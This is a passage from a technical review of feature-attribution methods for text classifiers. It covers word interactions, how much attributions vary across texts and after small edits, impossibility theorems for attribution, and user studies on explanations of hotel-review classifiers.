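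That number also depends on what counts as one interaction. Lou and colleagues use two types. An AND interaction takes effect when all its words are present, as in the definition above, and an OR interaction takes effect when at least one of them is. Suppose any of five synonyms is enough to raise the output by 1. One OR interaction can describe this, but it takes 31 AND interactions, with values of 1 and −1 that largely cancel. So cancelling terms that involve many words are not necessarily noise, because a simple rule can produce them. Lou and colleagues choose the mixture of AND and OR terms that gives the fewest large effects, so their counts cannot be compared with the numbers of Fourier coefficients in SPEX.

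A network differs from a linear n-gram model even when a short list of interactions can explain its output. In the reviews of more than 128 words, SPEX needed fewer coefficients than there were words, but each list describes only one review. The strength of an interaction in DistilBERT may change with the next review, while "not good" has the same weight in every text in an n-gram model.

### Masked texts and real ones

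All these figures come from texts with words removed. The random copies used to measure R² are missing about half their words, which makes them unlike real reviews. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, warn that a model may behave erratically on such inputs. If it does, the measured interactions would reflect the masking. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a similar objection to deletion tests.

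One reply is to fill the gaps with sampled words or symbols instead of a blank. Jumelet and Zuidema tested this on small recurrent networks that they had trained to perfect accuracy on artificial languages, so that they knew which symbols had to interact. In the simplest language, a string was valid if its first two symbols were identical. They scored each method by how highly it ranked the correct partner of a symbol, where 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is chance. These are the results for the Shapley interaction index, an extension of Shapley values to groups of features:

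| Task | Blank (all zeros) | Sampled replacements |
|---|---|---|
| First two symbols identical | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Matching brackets | 0.56 | 0.88–0.99 |
| Grammatical acceptability of English sentences | 0.75 | 0.70–0.71 |

Sampling worked much better on the artificial languages but slightly worse on English, where the model was RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. The English result is harder to interpret because nobody knows RoBERTa's true interactions. Jumelet and Zuidema assumed that each word should interact most strongly with the word it depends on grammatically, and the network may not work that way. They also did not try the sampling method that did best on brackets, which takes the remaining symbols into account, on English.

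Lou et al. and Zhang, Cheng et al. instead replace a masked word's embedding with a vector chosen to represent "no information". This avoids giving the model a misleading word, but the input still doesn't correspond to any text that someone could write.

For a single pair of words, it is possible to avoid masking altogether by comparing four ordinary sentences. Replace "not" with "really" and "good" with "long", and compute

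$$v(\text{not good})-v(\text{not long})-v(\text{really good})+v(\text{really long})$$

where each term is the log odds for a sentence such as "The film was not good". In a linear model over single-word counts, the result is exactly zero. Any other value shows that the classifier is not additive over words on sentences that people do write. The size of the result still depends on the replacement words, because "long" may itself interact with "not".

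## How much do attributions vary between texts, and after small edits, in trained models?

Interactions between words make a word's contribution differ from one text to another. Some researchers measure these differences in trained models by comparing one word's attribution scores across many texts. Others edit a text slightly and compare the scores before and after.

### The same word in different sentences

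Javorský, Bojar and Yvon (2023), in *Assessing Word Importance Using Models Trained for Semantic Tasks*, measured the range of a word's scores directly. They trained one transformer to decide whether two sentences were paraphrases, and another to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (natural language inference). For each transformer, a second network, the interpreter, learned to mask as many words as possible without changing the transformer's decision. A word's score is the interpreter's probability of keeping it.

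Javorský and colleagues calculated the difference between the highest and lowest scores of each word that occurred at least 100 times in the training data and ten times in the validation data. The largest difference was around 0.5 for the paraphrase model and closer to 1, the maximum possible, for the inference model. They suggest that inference decisions often depend on one word or a few, especially when the two sentences contradict each other. If so, a word that determines one decision may be irrelevant to another.

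Some of this variation comes from the way they processed the scores. They rescaled the scores so that the lowest in each sentence became 0 and the highest became 1, which makes every score depend on the other words in the sentence. Suppose a linear model gave "dog" a contribution of 0.4 in every sentence:

| Contributions of the other words | Rescaled score of "dog" |
|---|---|
| from 0 to 0.8 | 0.5 |
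| from 0 to 0.3 | 1 |
| from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0 |

A fixed weight can therefore produce the largest possible difference. The gap between a word's highest and lowest scores also tends to grow with the number of sentences, and one unusual sentence can determine it. The standard deviation of the original scores would be more informative.

The scores do carry information about which words matter within a sentence. When Javorský and his co-authors removed the half of each sentence's words with the lowest scores from the inference model, the paraphrase model's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 78.0%. Removing half the words at random reduced it to about 60%.

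Lai and colleagues compared how varied the most important words were in linear and neural models. They trained each model on Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, single sentences from film reviews (the SST dataset), and genuine and fake hotel reviews. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, is non-linear but not a neural network.

| Model | Yelp accuracy | SST accuracy | Fake-review accuracy |
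|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 92.3% | 80.8% | 86.3% |
| XGBoost | 88.8% | 75.9% | 83.4% |
| LSTM with attention | 93.9% | 82.6% | 88.4% |
| BERT | 95.5% | 92.2% | 90.9% |

They then listed the most important words in each text and computed the entropy of the lists, which is low when the same few words keep appearing and high when the lists contain many different words. The LSTM usually had the highest entropy, BERT's was similar, and XGBoost had the lowest.

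An SVM's weights rank the whole vocabulary in one fixed order, and the list for each review contains that review's highest-ranked words. If "delicious" ranks above "fresh" in one review, it does so in every review that contains both. In a neural model, the order can reverse. Such reversals would raise the entropy, but so would fixed weights that were largest for rare words. Entropy is therefore only indirect evidence of context-dependence. Counting reversals would be a better test, because ranking words by an SVM's weights never produces any.

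The SVM's list is also based on the size of each word's weight, while the LSTM and BERT lists are based on attention. Attention measures how much of a token's vector enters an average, not how much the token changes the output.

Lai and colleagues also used LIME and SHAP, which measure importance the same way for every model. Whichever method they used, the SVM's important words resembled XGBoost's more than either resembled the LSTM's. XGBoost can also represent interactions, so non-linearity alone does not explain why the neural models differed.

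The SVM implementation in this comparison returned only a label, so Lai and colleagues gave LIME a probability of 0.999 for one class and 0.001 for the other. In a review far from the decision boundary, hardly any of LIME's 1,000 altered copies would change the label, so every word would score close to zero. The same words could have large scores in a borderline review. Because LIME was explaining a step function rather than the SVM's weighted sum, its scores could vary with context even though the weights did not.

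### Characters within words

Character-level networks are a simpler case, because linguists often know which characters should matter. Godin, Demuynck and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction*, trained convolutional and recurrent networks to predict grammatical features of single words in Finnish, Spanish and Swedish. In the Spanish adjective "económicas", for example, the "a" marks the feminine and the "s" marks the plural. The networks received only the word itself, so a character's context was the rest of the word. Average accuracy was about 95% for Finnish and between 88% and 91% for the other two languages.

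To assign credit, Godin and colleagues extended contextual decomposition, a method for recurrent networks, to convolutional ones. The method splits every number $z$ inside the network into a part $\beta$ from the chosen characters and a part $\gamma$ from everything else:

$$z=\beta+\gamma$$

A convolution is easy to split because it is a weighted sum. For the function $\max(0,z)$, the method adds the parts in every possible order and averages the resulting changes, as in the Shapley value calculation. At a max-pooling step, it finds the window with the highest total and passes on that window's two parts. The final score is the class's weights multiplied by the last $\beta$.

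The middle step shows how context affects the score. Ignoring constants, suppose the chosen characters supply $\beta=3$. If the rest of the word supplies $\gamma=2$, the output is 5 and the chosen characters' share is 3. If the rest supplies −2, the output is 1. The chosen characters add 3 when they come first and 1 when they come second, so their share falls to 2, the average of these.

In *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method*, Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues (2021) extended the method to networks with attention. They handled interactions differently at the softmax step, setting $\beta$ to the result for the chosen tokens alone and $\gamma$ to the remainder. This puts the whole interaction into $\gamma$, so the chosen tokens' score depends less on context there than it would under averaging.

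Godin and colleagues first tested their version on a case with a known answer. They added an artificial character to Spanish words so that it perfectly predicted whether a word was singular. The network then classified every singular word correctly, and the artificial character always had the highest score. When the character was equally common in singular and plural words, its contribution became irrelevant.

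They then compared the scores with linguists' segmentations for 755 pairs of a word and a grammatical feature. Among runs of consecutive characters, the linguists' segment was one of the two highest-scoring runs of its length in 76% to 93% of cases, depending on the language and network. When they allowed any set of characters, the figure was above 67% for Spanish and Swedish and above 50% for Finnish.

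These are the single characters that most often had the highest score in correctly classified words:

| Feature | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish past tense | i 71%, t 8% | i 69%, t 22% |
| Spanish feminine | a 77%, ó 14% | a 69%, i 16% |
| Swedish plural | n 21%, a 18%, r 15% | n 25%, r 19%, a 14% |

In Finnish and Spanish, one character usually ranked first, much as it would if it had a large fixed weight. A wider spread is expected in Swedish, which has several plural endings. The percentages measure only how often each character ranked first, so its score might still have varied a lot between words.

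Some combinations went beyond what a linear n-gram model stores. In the Swedish word "kronor", where "or" is the plural ending, the convolutional network's highest-scoring pair was "o" and "r". The recurrent network scored that pair second, behind "k" and "r", the first and last letters. A model over character bigrams has no feature for "k" and "r" here because they are five places apart.

The effect of context was clearer in Spanish verbs. Many words, such as "gusta" ("likes"), end in "a" without being feminine. The convolutional network wrongly labelled 44 such words feminine and correctly rejected 199. The strongest evidence for the feminine did not differ significantly between the two groups ($p=1.000$), but the difference in the strongest evidence against it was borderline ($p=0.070$). In "gusta", the final "a" counted towards the feminine, but the stem "gust" outweighed it.

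A linear model could reach the same decision with a positive weight for a final "a" and a negative weight for "gust", so a change in the prediction doesn't imply that the contribution of "a" changed. But the strongest positive evidence differed between these words and 219 correctly labelled feminine words ending in "a" ($p<0.001$). This could mean that "a" had a different score, or that the feminine words contained other feminine patterns.

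### Recent tests with small edits

In a linear model over word counts, replacing one word removes one term from the log odds and adds another, while all the other words keep their scores. In a linear model over n-grams of two to four characters, replacing a character in the middle of a text removes the nine n-grams that cover it and adds nine new ones, and the rest contribute exactly as before. In a neural model, an edit can also change the scores of the unedited text, and several studies have measured these changes.

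*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces words with synonyms and computes SHAP values for three transformers. It summarises the explanations for each set of texts, original or edited, in a stability score, where 1 would mean identical explanations. The score is the average cosine similarity between explanations of different sentences with the same label, so it does not compare a sentence with its own edited version. If the explanations list an attribution for each word in the vocabulary, two sentences with no words in common have a similarity of 0 even under a linear model. A low score is therefore not evidence of instability, and a change in the score after editing is a poor measure of how far individual attributions moved.

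Two studies of language models compared token attributions for a prompt and an edited version of it. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that the ranking of tokens and the top five stayed largely the same on average, with modest variation under paraphrasing. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) found less agreement after small edits. It listed the important tokens for each version and measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average was 0.62 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. For lists of equal length, this means that about 77%, 62% and 61% of the tokens stayed on the list. The test used only ten prompts, and all three models are old.

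Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) give an example with individual scores in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*. They used LIME to explain a diagnosis that a DistilBERT model predicted from a patient's description of heartburn. They then changed one "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked", and the predicted diagnosis stayed the same.

| Word | LIME score before | LIME score after |
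|---|---|---|
| heartburn | 1.77 | 2.16 |
| eat | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| vomit, then puked | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| choking | 0.26 | 0.35 |

"Eat" lost nearly half its score although it was not edited. The replacement for "vomit" scored almost the same as "vomit" had. In a linear model over word counts, "eat" would have stayed at 0.59.

The similarity of the two explanations was anywhere from 0.10 to 0.90, depending on how Burger and colleagues measured it. To find out how much the choice matters, they searched for edits that would reduce the similarity to 50% while keeping the predicted class. They ran the search on tweets averaging 11 words and on symptom descriptions averaging 29. They then recalculated the success rate, giving partial credit when a word's replacement had a similar meaning:

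| Measure of similarity | Tweets, exact words | Tweets, credit for synonyms | Symptoms, exact words | Symptoms, credit for synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 100% | 86% | 100% | 96% |
| Jaccard index | 88% | 0% | 98% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule | 83% | 2% | 92% | 0% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 7% | 0% | 8% | 0% |

A linear model would also have looked unstable by the Jaccard index. Suppose an explanation lists six words, the edit replaces two of them with synonyms, and both synonyms appear in the new list. Four words are on both lists and eight are on at least one, so the index is 0.5, although no unedited word's score has changed. Kendall's tau, as used here, counts the positions where two lists differ, so if two words with nearly equal scores swap places, it counts two differences. Burger and colleagues attribute the success rate of almost 100% under this measure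 to LIME's own instability.

Larger changes in the explanations also required worse texts. To reduce the similarity to 30% for a description of headaches, the search changed "pain relievers" to "agony relievers" and "I have tried" to "I ai strived". Even then, "headaches" remained the most important word, with a score close to its original 2.80.

A test of an attribution method may need to do more than keep the predicted class the same. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that a fair test should compare only inputs with nearly equal logits, because a faithful explanation should change when the network's output changes substantially. Their experiments use images, but the argument applies equally to text. In methods whose scores add up to the difference from a baseline output, any change in the output must change at least one score.

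### Earlier tests and worst cases

An earlier study, *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022), searched for word replacements that change the attributions as much as possible without changing the predicted class. Its algorithm goes through a text's words, starting with those whose removal most alters the explanation, and chooses from up to 15 similar words the replacement that changes the attributions most. The study tested the algorithm on five datasets with six neural architectures, using gradients, integrated gradients and attention as explanations.

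The correlation between the original and new integrated-gradients scores was −0.07 in one example, a news item about a Romanian air base, and 0.18 in another, a film review. Random replacements from the same lists of similar words lowered the correlations much less, so these examples show how far a determined search can lower the correlation, not what an ordinary edit does. Some replacements also changed the meaning, such as "rumsfeld" to "clinton" in the news item and "power" to "wattage" in the review.

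The news item also illustrates the objection that Kiourti and colleagues raised. The probability of the class "World" fell only from 0.99 to 0.97, but the log odds against all other classes fell from 4.60 to 3.48. The correlation also covers every token, including the replaced ones, so it would fall somewhat even for a linear model whenever a replacement had a different weight from the original. Ivankay and colleagues did not test a linear model, so the size of that effect is unknown.

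For gradients and integrated gradients, no architecture was clearly more robust than the others. Attention weights in transformers were more robust than those in the LSTM, although BERT's later layers were more sensitive than its earlier ones. A follow-up, *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022), proposed judging a change in attributions relative to how noticeable the edit is. This would give less weight to cases such as "clinton".

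*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) deleted words instead of replacing them. Its procedure removes the least important word, recomputes the scores, and repeats for as long as the prediction stays the same. Often only one or two words were left, and the text made no sense to people, but the model was as confident as before. A linear model can also keep its prediction with one word left, but its loss of confidence can be calculated from the scores for the full text. If three words contribute 1 each and the constant is zero, the log odds are 3 and the probability is 0.95. With one word left, the log odds are 1 and the probability is 0.73. In a neural model, the scores for the full text may not be enough for this calculation, because the remaining words' scores may change after every deletion.

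Much of the early work on small edits used images. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) reports that after adding random noise too faint for people to notice, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000. The predicted label stayed the same and the confidence barely changed. The figure does not carry over to text, where even the smallest edit replaces a whole character, but the paper's analysis applies to any differentiable model.

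### Three causes of variation

A score for an unedited word can change because the model's features interact, because the attribution method draws random samples, or because the baseline is different. The evidence above mixes these causes in unknown proportions.

For gradient scores, Ghorbani and colleagues describe the effect of the model itself with a formula. If an edit changes the input by a small amount $\delta$, the gradient of the output $S$ changes by approximately

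$$\nabla S(x+\delta)-\nabla S(x)\approx H\delta,\qquad H_{ij}=\frac{\partial^2S}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}$$

In a linear model, $H$ is zero and the gradient never changes. In an additive model, only the diagonal entries can be nonzero, so editing feature $j$ cannot change the gradient for a different feature $i$. The off-diagonal entries measure interactions between pairs of features for very small changes.

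The formula also explains why context has only a limited effect on a linear model's attributions when its output is a probability. If the output is $g(w\cdot x)$, as in logistic regression, the gradient is $g'(w\cdot x)\,w$. An edit multiplies every score by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. In a network with many hidden units, each unit has its own factor, so the ranking and even the signs can change. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) similarly concludes that the stability of other attribution methods depends partly on how smooth the model is. Ghorbani and colleagues say that fragile explanations don't mean the methods are broken. The gradient may be correct for both inputs, because the network responds differently to them.

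Sampling noise arises when a method tests only some of the possible deletions. In the model where "good" adds 1 on its own and −1 after "not", the Shapley value of "good" is 0, but software that samples one order at random returns either 1 or −1. Averaging 100 independently sampled orders gives a standard deviation of 0.1, so two runs on the same text typically differ by about 0.14. LIME's random deletions also cause sampling noise. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) concludes that LIME is inherently unstable on text, but leaves open how much the classifier being explained amplifies the instability. LIME's scores can also change if its bandwidth differs between the two texts.

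The baseline affects attribution scores even without randomness. In a linear model, the baseline cancels when two texts are compared, provided the software uses the same one for both. If the software chooses a new baseline for each text, even a linear model's scores will vary.

When features interact, moving a shared baseline can shift a feature's score by different amounts in different texts, which changes the measured context-dependence. For the function $x_1x_2$ with $x_1=1$ and a baseline of zeros, the Shapley value of $x_1$ is 0.5 when $x_2=1$ and 1 when $x_2=2$. Moving the baseline of $x_1$ to 0.5 lowers the first value by 0.25 and the second by 0.5, so the difference between them falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

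In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) applied LIME and SHAP to a linear SVM and a two-layer neural network trained on artificial data with two features. The explanations of neighbouring points were stable for the SVM but varied considerably for the network. Since the methods were the same, the difference must come from the classifiers or from how the methods respond to them.

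A linear model has no interactions between words, which also removes the sampling noise. On a linear model over word counts, one sampled order gives the exact Shapley value, and LIME's fit is almost exact whichever perturbed copies of the text it draws. The noise in the "not good" example exists only because the two words interact. A method that gives stable results on a linear model may therefore still be noisy on a network.

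Telling the causes apart takes two checks, the first of which is to run the method on a linear classifier over raw counts, with the log odds as output. An unedited word should have the same score in every text. If it doesn't, the cause is something in the set-up, such as a baseline that changes with the text, rescaling within each sentence, or the use of labels instead of log odds. This check would have revealed the rescaling in the study by Javorský and colleagues and the step function in the one by Lai and colleagues.

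The second check is to run the method repeatedly on the network with the same text and different random seeds. Suppose a word's score has a standard deviation of 0.30 across edited texts and 0.10 across repeated runs. If the noise is independent of the edits, removing it leaves a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.30^2-0.10^2}\approx0.28$. With a fixed baseline and log odds as the output, this remaining variation comes from interactions. If the repeated runs also had a standard deviation of 0.30, there would be no evidence that the edits affected the score.

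*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared the robustness of LIME, SHAP and a third method for logistic regression and naive Bayes on numerical tabular data. SHAP was the most robust when measured by how fast explanations changed with the input. LIME appeared the least robust overall, although its scores were the most accurate. Neither classifier has interactions on the log-odds scale, so the differences in robustness must come from the methods and their settings, including the output scale.

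The studies of edited texts described above tested only neural models, so they lack the first check. In the heartburn description, the score for "eat" fell from 0.59 to 0.33, but the published scores don't separate LIME's sampling noise from DistilBERT's response to "lots" and "puked". Running LIME about 20 times on each version of the description would give an estimate of how much each contributed.

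## What can a reader conclude from an attribution about other texts?

LIME gave "eat" a score of 0.59 in the heartburn description. A reader may want to use that score to guess how the classifier would classify another patient who mentions eating, or what would happen if this patient mentioned it twice. In a linear model over word counts, the word's weight is enough to answer both questions. For neural models, researchers have proved that such questions can't always be answered from a score, and others have tested what people learn from highlighted text in practice.

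### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether a feature's score reveals how the model would respond if that feature changed. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if the scores always add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function. The word describes the method here, not the model.

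SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

The reader in the theorem sees only the score and has to choose between two descriptions of the model, such as "the output rises when this feature increases" and "the output falls". Specificity is the probability of accepting the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Bilodeau and his co-authors take the lowest value of each over all the models that fit the description. For any rule the reader might use, they prove that

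$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit, so by this measure no way of interpreting the scores is better than ignoring them.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that part of the baseline lies outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a simple piecewise linear shape further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second assumption, but linear models don't, because their behaviour near one input determines their behaviour everywhere.

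A model that uses only one feature is enough to show how the proof works. The two properties then force the score to be

$$a_j=f(x_j)-E[f(X_j)]$$

where $X_j$ is drawn from the baseline. The score is a difference between two heights of the curve, and the slope at $x_j$ does not enter into it. Here are four functions with an input of 2 and a baseline of 0, where the output is 0:

| Shape of the function | Output at 2 | Score | Effect of a small increase at 2 |
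|---|---|---|---|
| rises by 0.5 per unit throughout | 1 | 1 | output rises |
| rises to 3 at an input of 1, then falls by 2 per unit | 1 | 1 | output falls |
| rises to 1 at an input of 1, then stays flat | 1 | 1 | no change |
| rises to 1 at an input of 1, then falls by 1 per unit | 0 | 0 | output falls |

A positive score does not imply that increasing the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the feature has no effect, though both inferences are common. Bilodeau and colleagues found the second inference in a study of cancer trials, which concluded that eligibility rules with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment.

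None of the four functions contains an interaction, since each has only one feature. Attributions can therefore also mislead a reader about an additive model, if it is nonlinear in any feature. A linear model avoids this problem because its output changes at a constant rate with each feature. Dividing the score by $x_j-x'_j$ gives that rate, the weight, which determines the effect of any change in the feature. The sign of the score alone is not enough, because SHAP gives an n-gram with a positive weight a negative score in any text where it occurs less often than average.

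### From continuous features to words

Text is discrete, but Bilodeau and his co-authors expect the proof to extend to discrete features with more than a few values, which could include n-gram counts. Methods that mask words give each word only two states, present and masked. With two states, a word's effect can't be nonlinear, so in an additive model its score would be exactly the effect of removing it. The two inferences can then fail only if the model has interactions between words.

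In the "not good" example, "good" has a Shapley value of 0, but masking it changes the output from −1 to 0. The same failure occurs with a positive score in the averaging model from the discussion of attention, where the output is 2 for "good", 5 for "superb" and 3.5 for "superb good". If a blank text has an output of 0, adding "good" raises the output by 2 when the text is blank and lowers it by 1.5 when "superb" is present, so the Shapley value of "good" in "superb good" is the average, 0.25. Yet deleting "good" from "superb good" would raise the output to 5, and adding a second "good" would lower it to 3.

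Conclusions about other texts have even less support. With a blank baseline, the Shapley values for "superb good" depend only on the model's outputs for the blank text, each word alone, and both words together. Two networks could give the same outputs for these four inputs but different outputs for "superb food". To infer anything about "superb food" from the attribution, a reader needs to know more about the model, such as that it is linear.

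### How much knowledge of the model is enough?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, studied how much the reader must already know. They start with a class of functions that the model could belong to. Seeing the prediction for one input narrows the class to $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$, and seeing the explanation as well narrows it to $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$. The explanation is informative if, for a random sample $S$ of other inputs,

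$$\Pr\big(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\big)>0$$

The explanation must have some chance of ruling out a pattern of predictions on the sample that the prediction alone would have allowed.

If the reader knows that the model is linear, the gradient and prediction at one input determine the whole function. Knowing only that the function is very close to linear is not enough. For example, $x+0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.001, but its slope varies between −9 and 11. Günther and his co-authors prove that the gradient is completely uninformative for functions with such small wiggles. It becomes informative again if the reader knows a limit on how quickly the slope can change.

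Their results for SHAP are similar. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, and even for additive models made of such trees, but informative when depth is limited. This is because the SHAP values of an input depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with it. When features are continuous, two random inputs almost never share a value, so a deep tree can give any predictions on a sample without changing the explanation.

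That step does not work for n-gram counts, because most counts are zero and any two tweets therefore share most of their feature values. Günther and his co-authors state their results for tabular data, and the negative result for SHAP may not hold for text classifiers. The positive results are also modest, because an explanation counts as informative even if it restricts the model only in a tiny region around the input. Günther and his co-authors suggest giving readers extra information, such as how stable the model or the explanation is near the input.

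### Worst cases and trained networks

Both sets of theorems are about what some model in a class could do. A network trained on real text may behave much more regularly than the functions in the proofs. In the SPEX experiments, for example, fixed word weights explained more than half of the variation in DistilBERT's output across masked copies of a review.

Bilodeau and his co-authors also studied two settings closer to typical cases. The first was models of the form $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the score and the slope had different signs at least a quarter of the time.

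They then trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, ten networks per dataset. For 20 test examples each, they checked whether the scores could predict if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature. They tested changes of up to 10% of the feature's range in each direction. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, perhaps because those networks were simple. On images, no method did much better than chance. The experiments did not include text, and a 10% change in one pixel has no close equivalent in a sentence.

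Their remedy is to query the model directly. To find out whether one feature matters, try $n$ random values within a range $\delta$ and see whether any of them changes the output by more than $\varepsilon$. This never raises a false alarm. If the output can change by at most $L$ per unit, the probability of detecting a feature that matters is at least

$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

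When $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)=0.1$, 22 queries are enough for a 90% chance. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. In one of the paper's examples, ten features take about 20,000 queries. Many questions about text need far fewer because they concern a specific edit, and running the classifier on the text with and without that edit gives the exact answer.

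### An experiment with hotel reviews

Highlights might still teach people something useful that a worst-case theorem doesn't capture. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested this with classifiers that distinguish genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People classify only about 60% of these reviews correctly, so participants had few useful expectations about which words should matter. A logistic regression over TF-IDF values was 87.8% accurate, and BERT was 89.8% accurate.

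The study had 173 participants, about 25 for each combination of classifier and explanation. For each review, a participant first guessed the classifier's answer and then had three minutes to edit the text to make the classifier less confident. Edits could not change the experience the review described, so participants could replace "My husband and I" with "We" but could not invent unfriendly staff. The confidence updated as they typed, and they made an average of 7.5 edits per review.

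Each person worked through 20 training reviews and ten test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews. Highlights appeared only in training, so the test measured what participants had learned about other texts. The groups saw different explanations:

- For the logistic regression, one group saw the model's own weights as highlights and a control group saw none.
- For BERT, separate groups saw LIME scores, integrated gradients or no explanation.
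- Two more BERT groups saw highlights from a linear "student" model, which the researchers had trained to imitate BERT's predictions on 13,700 other hotel reviews. It agreed with BERT on 88.2% of them. One of these groups also saw a list of global cue words, the 20 words with the largest student weights for each class.

Confidence reductions in the table are in percentage points:

| Classifier and explanation | Correct guesses | Confidence reduction, training | Confidence reduction, test | Predictions flipped, test |
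|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, none | 53.1% | 8.0 | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Logistic regression, weights | 54.5% | 21.3 | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 10.7 | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 10.2 | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| BERT, student weights | 60.5% | 22.6 | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| BERT, student weights and cue words | 55.7% | 29.9 | 23.6 | 31.6% |

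Integrated gradients helped participants edit the review in front of them, but the advantage almost disappeared in the test. LIME didn't help in either phase. Student weights with cue words helped in both, with an estimated gain over no explanation of 14.3 points in the test (95% confidence interval 8.7 to 19.9).

The other gains in the test are less certain. For the logistic regression, the paper's text reports a gain of 3.0 points, significant at the 5% level, but its table of estimated effects reports 2.9 points, significant only at the 10% level, with an interval from −0.2 to 6.0. For student weights without cue words, the estimated gain is 5.0 points, with an interval that also includes zero, from −0.7 to 10.7.

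The comparison between student weights and the two local methods is consistent with fixed weights being easier to learn from than scores that vary with context, because all three groups saw highlights in the same format. If "family" has the same colour in every review, a participant can remember it and use it in the next one. But the student was also trained on BERT's predictions for thousands of reviews, so its weights contained information that a local explanation of one review lacks, which could also explain the result.

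A list of cue words also suggests what to insert, whereas highlights can mark only words already in the review and so suggest what to delete. In the test, 18.2% of participants' insertions contained a cue word. Arora and colleagues did not give any group a similar list made from LIME scores or integrated gradients averaged over many reviews, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of fixed weights from the benefit of a list. The logistic regression group didn't receive a list either, which may partly explain why its gain in the test was so small.

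The student is a useful guide to BERT even though BERT is not linear. It disagreed with BERT on nearly one review in eight, so a participant relying on its weights would sometimes be wrong about BERT. Still, weights that are right on average were apparently more useful for lowering BERT's confidence than scores for individual reviews.

### Guessing the classifier's answer

None of the explanations, not even the exact weights of the logistic regression, significantly improved participants' guesses. Someone who knows that a word counts towards "fake" can make a useful edit, but to predict the model's answer they have to add up the weights of all the words in the review. Arora and colleagues cite a study of house-price models in which people could predict the output of a linear model with two features but not one with eight. Context-independent weights make it possible to calculate the model's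 answer, but few people could do so in their heads for a whole review.

Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, found a similar result with three neural detectors. Their 36 participants, all with a background in computer science, saw a detector's decisions on one set of documents and predicted its decisions on a second set. They then saw explanations for the first set and predicted the second set again.

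| Explanation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Agreement with "I understand why" (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 3.60 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 3.06 |
| Anchors | 69.4% | 69.9% | 2.57 |

Only the fall for LIME was statistically significant ($p=0.006$), yet participants rated LIME the most useful. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that LIME's short lists may explain the fall, since LIME showed ten words and SHAP scored every word. Sampling noise could also have contributed. When they ran LIME five times on the same document, agreement between runs was only 0.136, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Participants may therefore have learned patterns that another run would not have shown. The groups were small, and one study can't establish that LIME generally makes people worse at this task.

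Larger units of text may be more useful than single words. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used a language model instead of a human reader. The model received a description of the most important part of another model's input and had to predict that model's answers to altered questions. Among the attributions, descriptions of the highest-scoring sentence helped most, while descriptions of the highest-scoring word had almost no effect or made the predictions worse. The paper's explanation is that a single word often lacks the context needed to predict the answer, as one would expect if the word's contribution depends on that context.

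### Linear and neural highlights as advice

In another experiment with the hotel reviews, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, asked 480 people to judge whether a review was fake, rather than to predict the classifier's answer. The reviews had ten highlighted words, chosen using the weights of a linear SVM, LIME applied to BERT, or BERT's attention. Half of the participants first studied ten examples with explanations.

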